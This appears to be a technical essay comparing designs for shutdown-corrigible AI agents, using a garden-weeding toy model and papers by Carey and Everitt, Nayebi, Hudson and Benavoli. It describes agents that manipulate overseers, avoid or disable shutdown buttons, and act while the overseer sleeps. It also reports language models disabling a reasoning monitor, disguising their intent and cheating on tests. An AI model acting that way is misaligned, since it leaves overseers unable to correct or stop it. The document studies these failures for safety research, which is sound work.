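A working button protects H only if she presses it when she should. Carey and Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, included her part in *Human Control*. In their model, R makes a first decision, H either orders a shutdown or doesn't, and R makes a second decision. They define three conditions:

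- **Obedience.** If H orders a shutdown, R and any sub-agents are certain to shut down. This includes orders that H would never normally give.
- **Vigilance.** H orders a shutdown whenever, given what she has seen, she would be better off on average with R switched off. She may also order one at other times.
- **Caution.** Shutting R down leaves H no worse off on average than a neutral level of 0. This rules out an R that makes itself indispensable so that nobody dares to turn it off.

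An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it obeys, is cautious and ensures that H is vigilant. Such an agent never lowers H's expected utility below 0, and the proof doesn't use R's reward formula. Whenever H would be better off with R switched off, she orders a shutdown and R obeys. In all other cases, letting R continue is at least as good for her as shutting it down. Her expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be if R were shut down, which is at least 0 because R is cautious.

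*Human Control* proposes an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to the three conditions, but vigilance and caution are defined by H's true utility. An agent would need to know H's utility function to check them directly, and H would then have much less need for a button. The paper suggests approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools that detect lies, and penalties for irreversible side effects.

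Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, even though it doesn't depend on H's values. Suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has handed its work to other agents wouldn't stop that work.

The paper also gives an example in which working out what H wants is riskier than doing what she says. H wants one of three options, and R can either leave her alone or manipulate her. R believes that manipulation makes her name the next option on the list instead of the one she wants. Manipulation also brings some extra utility, so a CIRL agent manipulates her and then corrects for the shift it expects in her answer. If she is immune to manipulation, this correction gives her the wrong option, for an average utility of −2/3. An R that leaves her alone and follows her instructions gets 2/3 whether or not she is immune.

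### Preparing for an order without influencing it

*Human Control* analyses a method called causal indifference, which it credits to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor. R evaluates each plan in two imagined cases. In one, no shutdown order comes, whatever R does. In the other, an order always comes, and R loses *k* if it or any sub-agent keeps running. R chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[*N* | do(no order)] − *k* × Pr(still running | do(order))

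*N* is R's normal reward. The word "do" means R imagines someone setting the button by hand, so R can't treat the button's position as evidence about anything else.

Causal indifference removes two faults in the utility indifference formula of Soares and colleagues. Their agent had a reason to build an arm that pressed the button whenever a coin came up tails. If R merely imagines the button unpressed, the coin is still equally likely to come up tails, so R gains nothing by building the arm. Their agent also left the shutdown code out of the machines it programmed. R has a reason to include the code, because it loses *k* in the second case if those machines keep running.

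The method also works in Game 7, where the barrel brings R an extra 0.01. Suppose H cares about bees and has told a faulty R to weed by hand, and suppose R can hear the stop signal while it weeds:

| R's plan | If no order comes | If an order comes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed by hand | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spray, filling up at the tap | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Spray, filling up at the barrel | 28.01 | −*k* | 28.01 − *k* |

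R goes to the tap if *k* is above 0.01, and H then shuts it down. Her expected reward rises from −1.05 to 1.45, the same as in Game 3. The signal has to reach a robot that is weeding because the penalty applies to harmless work too. If the signal didn't reach a weeding robot, a *k* above 1 would make a correct R go to the tap and switch itself off instead of weeding.

If the barrel brought R an extra 5, *k* would have to be above 5. A designer who doesn't know the figure can choose a much larger *k*, because *k* lowers R's score only for plans that would leave something running after an order. The general proof in *Human Control* uses a much larger *k* in this way, and its rule would put *k* above 56 in the garden.

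The method therefore tolerates a reversed sign in the task reward, but it has other requirements:

- **Some obedient plan must exist.** R can't obey if nothing it does would bring about a shutdown.
- **R must know what shutdown is.** If its model treats "off" and "wheels halted" as the same action, it will expect no penalty for halting while the sprayer runs.
- **The penalty must have the right sign.** Otherwise, R earns *k* by staying on.
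- **The best plan must leave H vigilant and be cautious.** The method assumes this and does nothing to bring it about.

A small change to the garden shows how the last assumption can fail. Suppose the barrel is gone, but spraying at night brings R an extra 0.01. R would obey an order at night, so it expects no penalty. It therefore sprays while H is asleep. No value of *k* would change this, because R isn't disobeying anyone. The paper has a similar example in which R's task gives it reward for manipulating a person. The person then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she wants, and her average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if R had shut down.

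### Five ranked goals

An agent could also have a direct goal of waiting for approval. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces R's single reward with five, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** R gets +1 for waiting for H's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** R loses reward for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
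3. **Truthfulness:** R gets +1 if everything it tells H is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** R loses reward for changing the prospects of a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing.
5. **Task:** R gets its ordinary reward, which can't be larger than *B* in either direction.

R maximises the weighted sum α₁*U*₁ + … + α₅*U*₅, where each weight is positive and larger than the next. The weights must also satisfy

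α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₄ > 2*B*α₅/|*c*|

where |*c*| is the smallest penalty, other than zero, that the fourth goal can give.

In the garden, the faulty formula assigns spraying a value of up to 54, so *B* is 54. If |*c*| is 1, the weights 219, 111, 110, 109 and 1 are large enough. An R that acts without asking loses 2 × 219 = 438 on the first goal. The most it could gain is 220 on truthfulness, 109 on impact and 108 on the task, a total of 437. It can't gain anything on switch access, because waiting never disables the switch.

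Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to a one-round version of the partially observable off-switch game in which R can also send H a message. Every optimal R waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimises its impact. Subject to these goals, it does its task as well as possible. The result doesn't depend on what H can see or how often she errs.

In the file-deletion example, always waiting lowered the payoff unless R could tell H which type of code it had. Nayebi's version allows such messages. But the theorem doesn't count the time H spends answering, and an R with these goals would ask before even trivial actions, such as moving a mug in the kitchen.

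### A reversed sign in the task and in the deference goal

The proof uses only the size of the task reward, so reversing its sign doesn't change whether R waits. A faulty R may value spraying at 54 when it is really worth −50, but neither figure is larger than *B*, so R asks first and H can refuse. The extra 0.01 from the barrel is also part of the task reward, so R asks before going there. However, a bug that multiplied the task reward by a hundred would break the limit, and R could then gain more than 438 by acting without approval. Separate code that caps the task reward would guard against this.

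The reversed sign can still affect what R tells H. Once R has satisfied the first four goals, it chooses the true message that leads to the highest task reward by its own formula. A faulty R might truthfully tell her that spraying clears more weeds than pulling them up, without mentioning the bees. The low-impact goal is meant to limit harmful omissions, but it may allow more than one message. Nayebi's proof that H benefits therefore assumes that she is vigilant and that shutting R down is no worse than neutral. If she approves everything, R can do harm while obeying her.

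A reversed sign in the deference goal is much worse. R then gets 219 for acting or switching itself off and loses 219 for waiting, so it never asks. If it also has the faulty task formula, it sprays immediately. The large weight that protected H from an error in the task now prevents the task reward from correcting the error in deference.

Engineers are more likely to find this second error, though. In the simple game, the deference goal only records whether R waited, so they could check it without knowing H's values. This is close to the small verified module that Carey wanted. The goal would be harder to check in a language model, where Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model assigns to stopping its output.

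### Small errors over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the result to several rounds and to goals that R has learned imperfectly. R fails if, in any round, it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. Over *T* rounds, the probability of failure is at most

(ε_plan + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × *C* × (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ^−(*T*−1))

Here ε_model is the largest error in R's estimate of its total reward in any situation, and ε_plan is how far R's plan falls short of the best one. *C* shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen, and γ is the discount factor.

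The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. A learned deference goal could be accurate on average and still have the wrong sign in the rare situations where H wants to stop R.

The last part of the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds because misbehaviour in a late round hardly affects R's discounted total. If γ is 0.05, this part is 421 for three rounds and about 168,000 for five. The errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

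Nayebi's theorem covers only agents that give very little weight to future rewards. It requires three safety margins to each be larger than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *M* is the largest possible reward in a round. The margin for the fourth goal is less than α₄, and *M* is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are all larger. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. This is stricter than the limit of 1/3 that Nayebi gives for the best case. Nayebi suggests capping rewards for larger values of γ but does not derive a bound for that case.

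Sub-agents inherit the five goals by construction. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can rewrite an agent, no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate the conditions. Testing over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the test in the proof declares an agent safe if its estimated violation rate is below a quarter, so an agent that violated the conditions one time in ten would usually pass.

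### Rewriting a goal so that resistance gains nothing

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, keeps the agent's original goal, even if it is faulty, and changes how the agent earns reward for it. An update here means any change to the goal that people request through an approved channel, including a shutdown. The method has three steps:

1. Give R the option of refusing updates at no cost, so that every action comes in two versions, "accept" and "refuse".
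2. For each action, predict the total reward that R would get under its original goal if it took that action, refused updates and kept pursuing the goal.
3. Pay R this amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it accepts updates, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts. R considers only this immediate payment.

Because R can refuse an update without penalty in the first step, it gains nothing by blocking updates in other ways that carry any penalty. R also gains nothing by refusing, because the third step credits it with everything it could have achieved by doing so.

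In Game 2, a faulty R that H has told to weed expects 28 from spraying if it refuses to shut down. The transformed R gets 28 + δ for filling its sprayer and accepting shutdown, but only 28 for filling it and refusing. It therefore accepts shutdown, even though its formula still has the wrong sign. H stops it, and her expected reward rises from −1.05 to 1.45.

The transformation does not help in Game 7. With free refusal, spraying is worth 28 via the tap and 28.01 via the barrel. The transformed R gets δ on either route, because it can be willing to accept an order even where no order can reach it, so it chooses the barrel. In Game 4, where neither route has an advantage, it is indifferent. In Game 6, where using the barrel lowers the payoff by 0.01, it chooses the tap.

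Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage an AI from blocking updates when doing so requires no sacrifice. He recommends designing the update channels so that disrupting them requires at least a small sacrifice. He also warns that an AI may prevent its own shutdown as a side effect of something else. In Carey's terms, the method removes R's incentive to get rid of the module but gives R no incentive to keep it. The method also requires R to be able to refuse, which is hard to combine with a module that always overrides R.

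Hudson proves that, under some conditions, the transformed agent accepts updates and performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The original goal must not place any value on its own survival, and R's actions must have the same effects whichever goal R has.

The basic method doesn't cover sub-agents. An extension also lets R refuse updates on their behalf, which removes its reason to build agents that resist correction. The extension adds a large penalty for building them anyway. It requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson assumes the designer has this list and leaves a general definition of these actions to later work.

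### Tests in gridworlds and language models

Hudson trained small neural networks to reach a goal in a grid. On the way, the agent had to cross two tiles, each of which triggered a shutdown nine times in ten unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. Only one tile was an approved channel. The agent was supposed to disable the other one and accept a shutdown from this one. He trained each type of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, the results were:

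| Training method | Reached the goal | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| Large reward for accepting shutdown | 85.9% | 9.4% |
| No option to refuse | 48.4% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 10.9% | 89.1% |

The transformed agents accepted almost every shutdown, since the tile triggered one only 90% of the time. When no approved shutdown was possible, they always reached the goal. The agents that could not refuse behaved like the faulty R in Game 4, and in 62.5% of runs they pressed the button that disabled the approved channel.

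In a second test, agents collected fruit and could receive an update that stopped them from picking unripe fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation. But agents trained with the reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for the supervised fruit that triggered an update. This is a milder form of the problem in Game 5.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. He told them a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they intended to cheat. When he told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When he described the transformed version of their goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as expected, because the transformation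 leaves the original goal in place.

This experiment changed only the prompt. It shows that the models could follow a description of the transformed goal, but a model might also stop resisting because the description implies that it should. Training a model on the transformed reward would be a better test.

### Putting the shutdown order above the task

Benavoli and colleagues, in their paper on incomplete preferences, keep the assistance game but change the kind of utility that R maximises. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that a large enough task reward can outweigh anything else. They drop this property and have R compare its options one level at a time. R first compares options by whether they respect the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only when options are equal in that respect.

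This resembles Nayebi's ranking but needs no limit on the size of the task reward. If H tells a faulty R to stop at the tap, R stops whether it expects a reward of 28 or 28 million from spraying.

The top level has to depend on what H says. R should prefer to be off after H says "shut down" and to stay on after H says "don't shut down". Benavoli and colleagues show that R can't be both useful and reliable about shutdown if it simply adds a fixed preference about shutdown to its task reward. They also note that R would have difficulty learning the right dependence from people's choices, so a designer would probably have to build it in.

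The definition of evading shutdown also matters here. If the top level covers only orders H has already given, a faulty R can go to the barrel before she gives one.

### What has to be correct in each design

The table compares the designs with an R that relies only on its uncertainty about H's values. The last column describes a faulty R in Game 7 when H cares about bees.

| Design | What must be correct | What can be wrong | Result in Game 7 |
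|---|---|---|---|
| Value uncertainty alone | Reward formula, prior and model of H | R's initial estimate of θ | Avoids the button |
| Causal indifference | Definition of shutdown; sign and size of *k* | Reward formula and prior | Goes to the button |
| Five ranked goals | Deference goal, weights and limit on the task reward | Sign of the task reward | Asks H first |
| Corrigibility transformation | R's belief that refusal is free; blocking updates must have a cost | Reward formula and prior | Avoids the button |
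| Shutdown ranked above the task | Definition of an order and of evasion | Size and sign of the task reward | Depends on whether evasion includes avoiding future orders |

The four alternatives to value uncertainty rely on fewer things being correct, and engineers can check many of those things without knowing what H values. But each alternative protects H only if she notices the problem and tells R to stop.

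### Value uncertainty as one safeguard among several

Benavoli and colleagues claim that R must be uncertain to defer to a fallible H. This is true if R's only reason to defer is that deferring serves H. Nayebi's agent defers even if it is certain of everything, because it earns reward for waiting. So not every design needs uncertainty, but uncertainty has advantages that a shutdown button lacks.

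One advantage of a correct value model is that it can prevent harm before H says anything. An R with such a model weeds by hand unless H tells it to spray. An R with a fixed goal of killing weeds and a perfect shutdown button would start spraying every time and rely on H to stop it.

Uncertainty can also give R a reason to keep H informed. As in Game 4, a correct R that H has told to spray expects about 0.25 more if she can still stop it. It would therefore not spray at night to gain an extra 0.01.

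A theorem in *Human Control* gives conditions under which R must keep H vigilant and obey the orders she actually gives. The theorem assumes that R is cautious, can reliably bring about a shutdown, and always shuts down when H would be better off with it off, but doesn't simply shut down every time. It also assumes that whenever H orders a shutdown or fails to be vigilant, R can't rule out that she would be better off with it off. Without this uncertainty, R could manipulate her, work out what she really wanted and act on that instead.

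The garden example roughly illustrates how two safeguards can work together. Suppose H cares about bees half the time. If R learns her values but has the faulty formula one time in ten and ignores the button, the chance that it kills bees she cares about is 5%. If R always tries to spray but obeys the button, and H fails to press it one time in ten, the chance is also 5%. If R learns her values and obeys the button, the chance falls to 0.5%, provided the two failures are independent.

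However, one safeguard can cancel another. Under causal indifference, R evaluates its task as though no order will come, so even a correct R assigns no value to giving H a second chance to stop it. It would spray at night for the extra 0.01. A designer could instead let R calculate its task reward as usual and add only the penalty for plans that would keep running after an order. In Game 7, a *k* above 0.08 would then bring a faulty R to the tap, since *k* would have to outweigh the 0.01 from the barrel and the 0.07 that R expects to lose from an accidental shutdown. But that 0.07 would also give a faulty R a reason to distract H from pressing the button.

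A single bug can also disable two safeguards. When OpenAI's team trained GPT-2, one bug reversed both the reward and the penalty. If the shutdown module shares code with the reward formula, H can't rely on the 0.5%.
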